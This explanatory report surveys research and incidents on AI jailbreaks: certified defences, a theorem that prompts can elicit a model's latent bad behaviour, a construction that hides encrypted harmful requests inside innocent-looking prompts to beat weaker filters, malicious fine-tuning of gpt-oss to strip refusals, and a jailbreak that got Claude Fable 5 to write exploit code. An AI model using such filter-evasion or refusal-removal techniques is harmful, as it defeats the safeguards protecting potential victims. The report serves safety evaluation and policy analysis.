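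Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, divide the prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker can change, and certify only against a limited number of changed tokens in the second part. They also report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that result comes from particular attacks and isn't part of the guarantee.

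The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that scrambles characters, assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from GCG and one other attack. This assumption is more realistic, but a new attack may not behave like those two, so the result no longer covers every input of a given form.

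In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied the lists of numbers that a classifier produces from prompts, rather than the text itself. The classifier's last layer turns each list into a score. They drew boxes around the lists that came from known toxic prompts and asked whether every point in a box would score above the threshold. The last layer is simple enough that the lowest score in a box is always at one particular corner, so one calculation covers the infinitely many points in the box.

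All three classifiers failed. The failures are not very informative, because some of the known toxic prompts already scored far below the threshold, and a box that contains a missed example can't pass. A looser version of the test, which measures the share of a fitted cloud of toxic examples that scores above the threshold, gave 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but the reported precision implies that it then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. None of these results covers the layers that turn a prompt into numbers, where an attacker would do most of the damage.

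### Can a prompt always bring out what remains?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that the narrowness of these certificates is partly permanent, not just a sign of a young field. They proved that if a model keeps even a faint bad tendency of a certain kind, some prompt will bring it out.

They describe the model's probability distribution over text, M, as a mixture:

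M = αB + (1 − α)G.

B is a badly behaved component, G is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of B before the model reads any prompt. Training a model to behave well makes α small. The proof makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- B behaves badly after every possible prompt. On a scale from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), the average score of its next sentence is never above some negative number γ.
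- Text written by B stays recognisable. On average, each new sentence favours B over G by at least β, measured as the natural logarithm of how much likelier the sentence is under B.

A prompt then works like evidence about which component is writing. The odds in favour of B start at about α. If the prompt consists of sentences that B would write, each one multiplies the odds by about e^β or more, so n sentences raise them to about α · e^(βn). However small α is, the exponential eventually overtakes it, and the model continues the text much as B would. The theorem states that

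n = [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

sentences are enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε.

For Llama models and behaviours such as hostility to immigration, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about one to seven sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds at most 1.4 sentences, as does having the model write 1,000 answers and keeping only the best-behaved one.

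They couldn't extract B from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its writing as prompts for the original. The original began to misbehave after about three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

Limits on prompt length would therefore offer little protection wherever the assumptions hold. Even if α were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 47 sentences would be enough with β = 5, and current models accept far longer prompts. But the estimates concern opinions and personality and come from a stand-in for B, so they may be badly wrong for detailed help with a weapon. The required prompt could also be much longer if each new sentence adds less evidence than the last.

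The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the paper's summary suggests. The summary refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, and a language model normally gives almost every sentence some tiny probability. But the theorem requires the model to contain a component that keeps behaving badly whatever it reads. A model that might produce one harmful sentence and then apologise doesn't necessarily contain such a component, and Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how well the mixture describes real models. Their score also applies only to the next sentence, so the theorem doesn't show that a model that agrees to help would go on to give forty correct technical steps.

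The theorem is also about the model alone, without external safeguards. Even if a prompt makes the model write something harmful, an output filter can stop the user from seeing it.

The theorem doesn't apply if α is zero, meaning the capability has been removed rather than made rare. Even when B exists, a prompt can only make the model act as B would, so it can't supply knowledge that B lacks. A model whose developer kept dangerous material out of its training data might therefore agree to help and still give useless answers.

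*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) does not rule this out, though it may seem to. It studies when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. But its inputs are made of real numbers, and ordinary text reaches only scattered points among them. Even where a suitable text exists, it may not help an attacker. For example, many models will repeat a recipe that a user types in, but that user already has the recipe.

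### When a filter has less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering out malicious prompts before they reach the model can't work for every model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of malicious prompts for which any filter much faster than the model will fail to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

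The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after division by a number n. The setter knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to compute the answer faster.

If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the solver squares r ten times modulo n and gets 16. The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes far too large for a solver to find.

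The malicious prompts work in three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker replaces those random numbers with the bits from step 1, so the finished prompt reads like any other.
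3. The target model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter that could spot these prompts without spending the time to solve the puzzle would contradict the assumption.

The third step requires a model built for the purpose, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour is contrived. They argue, however, that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every model, but it doesn't show that a filter for Claude or GPT must fail. The result matters most to someone who has to filter a model they don't trust, since its maker could have planted this behaviour.

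Ordinary models could still have a milder version of the same problem. If the main model can read a cipher or a rare language that a small filter can't, the filter may let a harmful request through. A stronger filter can fix this, and the main theorem doesn't apply to filters about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the model. They also prove results for much stronger filters, but only if the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model has a public key. Their conclusion is about filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's newer classifiers, which partly use the model's internal activity.

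### Filters that read the answer

In the construction above, the model writes an openly harmful answer. A filter that reads outputs could block it, so the theorem about prompts gives no reason to expect output filters to fail. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

They also prove a theorem about outputs. For every model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even one that runs longer than the model. Here, though, the proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model. It hides a puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking answer, and the definition counts the answer as harmful because of what the puzzle conceals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reads the theorem the same way and notes that the new definition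 can count an answer as harmful even when the prompt was innocent.

This matters little for a readable nerve agent recipe, and more for answers whose harm lies in their consequences, such as a business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so. A filter might also miss an answer written in a code that only the user can read, although the model would have to be able to write in that code and not refuse to.

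Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that such a defence can't be perfect if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. The proof assumes that prompts form a continuous space, like points on a line. The defence must then also leave a prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe unchanged, because safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to it. Under further assumptions, some unsafe prompts also remain unsafe after rewriting.

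Text isn't continuous, so the paper also gives a version of its result for finite sets. In that version, a defence that makes every unsafe prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one, which loses information. This is hardly a problem for a developer, who would lose information on purpose by replacing every harmful request with the same refusal.

### What "exhaustive" can mean

A developer can honestly call an evaluation exhaustive if the claim names the requests, the permitted changes and the component the proof covers. For erase-and-check with Llama 2, the claim would be that for 92% of 520 listed requests, no added ending of up to 20 tokens gets the prompt past the filter. The proof doesn't show whether the 520 requests represent what attackers want, which depends on how the requests were sampled. It also doesn't cover reworded requests, which can only be tested by search.

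Restricting an AI agent's permissions limits what it can do in response to any prompt. The developer can examine the list of permitted actions instead of describing every possible prompt, and that list can be short enough to check completely. A chatbot has no such list, because its harmful output is text, and there are as many possible answers as there are prompts.

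## Testing an open-weight model by retraining it for harm

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and retrain it, so an attacker controls the model as well as the prompt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B by retraining it with less than $200 of computing. The released model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what a determined attacker could get from it, and it is more useful to ask how capable an attacker could make it.

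Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much harm it could do if someone retrained it for that purpose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought retraining might make it dangerous. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

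### An attacker with OpenAI's own methods

The threat model assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The obstacle must be mainly a lack of expertise, because the computing cost of training such a model is close to that budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $6 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

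The team first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web, answer expert questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and gave it a command line and a web browser.

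They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

### Below o3, and o3 below the threshold

Before retraining, gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A test that only counted refusals would not have shown how well the retrained model could answer these questions.

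The retrained gpt-oss was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where every model scored below the median expert. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Retraining hardly improved performance on cybersecurity tasks. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that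 many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

OpenAI calls its threshold for serious danger "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

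The margin below a High rating in biology may have been thin. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. The rating therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which tested whether the model could find mistakes in protocols. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either was to a High rating.

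METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent and part of the sixth. In its review, METR did not repeat the retraining or assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI had to approve the published review, but METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

### Absolute danger and added danger

The case for releasing gpt-oss combined two arguments. Let C(m) be the highest level of dangerous capability that the stated attacker can reach by retraining model m, and let T be the level at which the danger becomes unacceptable. The test of absolute danger is whether

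C(new model) < T.

Added danger, usually called marginal risk, is

C(new model) − max C(m), taken over all models m that attackers can already get.

The marginal-risk argument for open release is that an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another one, while everyone else gains a model they can study, adapt and run privately. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them.

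The danger added by gpt-oss seemed small but not zero. The retrained model was generally the best of the open models at biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. When Wallace and colleagues compared the models without retraining or browsing, at least one other open model came close to gpt-oss or beat it on most biology tests. They did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated the danger gpt-oss added.

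OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 during the testing. OpenAI used the scores of those two models to support its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

If developers compare each new model only with the best open model already released, small increases in risk can add up. In an invented example, the best open model scores 40 on a danger scale, the threshold is 60, and developers consider an increase of 3 points negligible. Seven successive releases could each pass this marginal test, and the seventh would score 61. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. An absolute test would stop the seventh release, but only if the threshold stays fixed and the measurement is good enough to detect that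 a model has crossed it.

Another argument for open release is that restricting it would leave a similar vulnerability in closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards if the company lets them fine-tune it. That is a good reason to test fine-tuning services too. But a company can inspect the training data that customers submit and cancel their access, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

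### Was the attempt strong enough?

A small gain from retraining, like a failed jailbreak, may only mean that the attempt was weak. A known-answer test could help here too. The developer would hide a skill in a copy of the model and check whether the retraining team recovers it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. They also tried other ways to improve the cyber results, such as training on a stronger model's solutions, and none added more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that they missed an easy improvement, but it is little evidence of what a larger project could achieve.

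METR notes that the threat model left out the case where a well-funded company retrains the model for legitimate biology and publishes the result. A novice attacker could then download a more dangerous model for free, without doing any retraining.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the conclusion also has to hold against future methods. Better ways of retraining or running models would probably raise C for many open models at once, so the whole group might move past T even while the added danger of gpt-oss stayed small. Newer models can also gain much more from extra computing at the time of use than gpt-oss did, so a test with a small token budget can badly understate what a model can do. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research in which raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks it could handle from about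 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to lower C before release by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, and over 90% contained too few to need further review. In the two-stage version, a classifier then decided which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

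The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about potentially dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when the format prevented them from comparing the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards added after training. Filtering also withstood retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

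Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which costs only roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. An attacker with a million dollars could spend 10,000 times as much. But O'Brien and colleagues say that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They add that nobody yet knows how the effort put into such data affects an attack's success.

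Filtering can't stop a model from using information that an attacker puts in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied passages. Someone who already has the right passage may not need the model as much. The results come from small models and multiple-choice questions about facts, so they do not show that filtering would stop a large model from working out a missing fact.

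OpenAI's own filtering had no visible effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text that gpt-oss saw from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. One likely reason this result differs from that of O'Brien and colleagues is that they removed far more of the relevant text. OpenAI's tests also covered practical problem-solving, not only facts.

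Removing a capability after training would be more convenient, because a developer could wait until a test revealed a problem. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried several methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. No method that could be applied after training both resisted retraining and left other useful skills intact.

### How far open models trail in 2026

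Open models have improved greatly since gpt-oss, which raises the baseline for any new release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has only a few tests of that kind. Lyptus Research separately estimated the gap at 5.7 months.

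AISI did not retrain or otherwise optimise the open models, so the gap between open and closed models could be smaller for an attacker who did. The gap may also change over time. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI says its results do not predict when open models will match them. Defenders have until then to fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar capabilities without safeguards.

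Models with equal scores can pose different risks, because some cost less to run. AISI estimates that a long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro got less far in each run.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for an open model requires malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate it rigorously. At least one developer has followed OpenAI's example. Before releasing the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab tested versions with refusals suppressed and ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond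 that of existing open models.

That case was easier to make for Inkling than it would be for a leading model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. But the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls such a comparison "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it or give it images and audio.

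For future models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. Before publishing any weights, it could, for example, offer monitored access or fine-tuning on its own servers. It could then watch how people try to misuse the model while it can still withdraw access.

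## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scale for rating jailbreaks

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, which is impossible once the weights have been published. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer, three days after launching them, to comply with a US government order. Anthropic said the order followed a report of a jailbreak.

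### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse of this ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

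Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, here meaning a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks could get past any safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

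That warning was reasonable. If the testers put in 3,000 hours and universal jailbreaks turn up at random, the rule of three still allows for a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. Five people working full time would reach 1,000 hours in about five weeks.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The firm calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

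Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown that night. Older Claude models stayed available.

On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

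### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the order ended, gives the fullest public account of the jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argues that this gave an attacker nothing new. It gave the same problems to less capable models, and many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and calls the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

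The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but it is less informative about the jailbreak technique. Weaker models could find these flaws because the flaws were easy to find, and a demonstration on easy problems gives only a lower bound on what the jailbroken model could do. A better test would take vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't, then count how many Fable 5 finds with the jailbreak. Anthropic reports no such test in its post, although it may have run one.

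The exploit is also harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only the "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classifies finding a vulnerability as low-risk dual use if other models or tools can already find it. It classifies developing exploits as high-risk dual use, which it expects Fable 5 to block, and makes no similar exception for exploits that other models can write. The safeguards therefore seem to have let through something that Anthropic meant them to block, even if the practical harm was negligible.

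### Why the government acted

The government had not published its order when *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) analysed it. The order's stated reason is known mainly from a letter, obtained by Reuters, that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to the Reuters report as relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

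Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that by 12 June officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic believed the jailbreak had prompted the order. The two explanations are compatible, because if the safeguards can fail, anyone with an account may get some of the underlying model's abilities, so who has an account matters more. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 can hardly be the whole explanation.

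There is a reasonable case for the suspension. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. On 12 June, officials could not be sure how much the technique would unlock, and much of the evidence that it was harmless came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Waiting also risked letting a foreign intelligence service use the model to find a vulnerability, which the government could not undo as it could a suspension.

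Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new leading models. The evidence on other models supports this. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it later found more in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card is dated nine days after the order ended. It is difficult to infer from these two cases what general rule, if any, the government had for how serious a jailbreak must be before it intervenes.

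Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so, with decisions made on technical grounds.

Personal relations may have mattered too. The software developer Willison quoted a news report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough, so that everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the order ending without anyone claiming that Fable 5 could no longer be jailbroken.

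Anthropic's account omits several facts that would help to settle the dispute. Anthropic summarises Amazon's report without reproducing it, and doesn't explain how the report reached the government. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no results from those tests. Nor does it say whether CAISI, if it did hold that view of the old safeguards, had told Lutnick so before the order.

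### Narrow, universal and harmful

Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company's defence relies on a distinction between three kinds of jailbreak.

A minor jailbreak gets a request past classifiers that would otherwise have blocked it, but only if the request is in the safety margin or, sometimes, the ambiguous area. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

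These categories combine two questions, how many things a jailbreak works on and how much harm each one does. For chemical or biological weapons, breadth is a fairly good guide to harm, because an attacker has to get many correct answers in a row. It is a poorer guide in cybersecurity, where a single unknown flaw in widely used software can let an attacker break into thousands of companies. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, but its rating scale allows for exceptions of this kind.

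"Universal" also has no agreed cutoff. FAR.AI requires a method to work on more than 75% of the requests in one domain. In Anthropic's public trial of February 2025, a single method had to get answers to all eight questions. Anthropic gave no number in either of its June statements about Fable 5, so it is unclear whether a method that worked on a third of harmful cyber tasks would count. The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is therefore open to some dispute, although nothing in the public record suggests that the Amazon technique came close to being universal.

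### The new classifier

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that when the technique gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to stop it. The retests by Nasr and colleagues showed that results like this, against a fixed attack, can reveal little about an attacker who adapts. Even with the original technique, an attacker who kept trying might eventually get through, unless Anthropic closed the account first. Better evidence came later in July, when Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, though that search did not adapt to the model either.

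Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. It did publish refusal rates on ordinary traffic for earlier classifiers. Even a small percentage matters because attacks are rare. If, hypothetically, one coding request in 10,000 were an attack and the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of the rest, it would block about 50 more harmless requests for every attack.

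When the new classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier prevents very little harm and may often only change which Claude model does the work. It would prevent more harm if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was trivial therefore weakens the case for the classifier, except as a way to get the model back on the market.

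### How the severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Security teams already rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable 5 returned.

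The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
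| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The score for capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the jailbreak supplies. It goes down if, for example, a jailbroken model produces ten supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real. Ease of weaponisation depends instead on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to make the jailbreak work.

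The assessor then combines the scores in three steps:

1. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.
2. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.
3. The assessor may raise that level if it seems to understate the real risk, but may not lower it.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, so that each is several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

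Exponential levels help explain why adding the scores could make sense. Expected harm is roughly the damage from one use of the jailbreak multiplied by the number of uses. If each extra point on an axis multiplies the harm by some factor, adding points is the same as multiplying the factors. Capability gain needs a special rule because a jailbreak that gives attackers no added capability does no harm however many people use it, and an ordinary sum would not produce that result.

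The drawback is that a lower score on one axis can offset a higher score on another. Suppose two hypothetical jailbreaks differ in only two scores. The first scores the maximum of 4 for capability gain and 0 for discoverability, because the researcher who found it has told only the developer. The second scores 3 and 1. They get the same total, although a developer might have good reason to fix the first one sooner.

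The scores for ease and discoverability depend on who is attacking. A technique that takes months of specialist work is out of reach for most criminals but not for a military intelligence service, the attacker in Lutnick's letter. An assessor thinking of ordinary criminals could rate a jailbreak medium while a government worried about foreign spies rates it high, and both could be applying the scale correctly. The draft scale would be easier to use consistently if each rating came with a threat model.

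*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the proposal with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams came to use all three because a severity score alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. The CJS scale instead combines severity and likelihood into one total. Anthropic's proposed response is specific only at the top of the scale, where the company promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

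### Log4Shell, before and after

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool or model could have found it then. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain, but it could score zero on breadth if the technique worked on nothing else, which would lower the total. However, the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. An assessor could therefore justify a rating of critical.

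Now suppose a jailbreak leads a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner can already detect it, so capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved.

The Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. The government could reply that the assessor should score the technique on the hardest flaws it can uncover, not just the ones Amazon published or reported. The scale makes the disagreement more precise, but resolving it would require further tests.

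Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's score can fall without any improvement in the safeguards. By AISI's estimate, leading open models trail the best closed ones by well under a year on cyber tasks. If that continues, a jailbreak that gives attackers a large advantage today may score close to zero within a year. Another company's weak safeguards could also lower the score, because a capability that anyone can get from a rival's model no longer counts as a gain. Wallace and colleagues warned of the same problem with open-weight releases, where small increases in danger can add up. A CJS-0 rating therefore means only that the jailbreak adds no danger beyond the baseline, and the capability itself may still be dangerous.

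### Companies that grade their own failures

An obvious objection is that the developer whose safeguards failed would rate the severity of the failure. A high rating could alarm customers and lead to another government order, so the developer has a strong incentive to keep the rating low.

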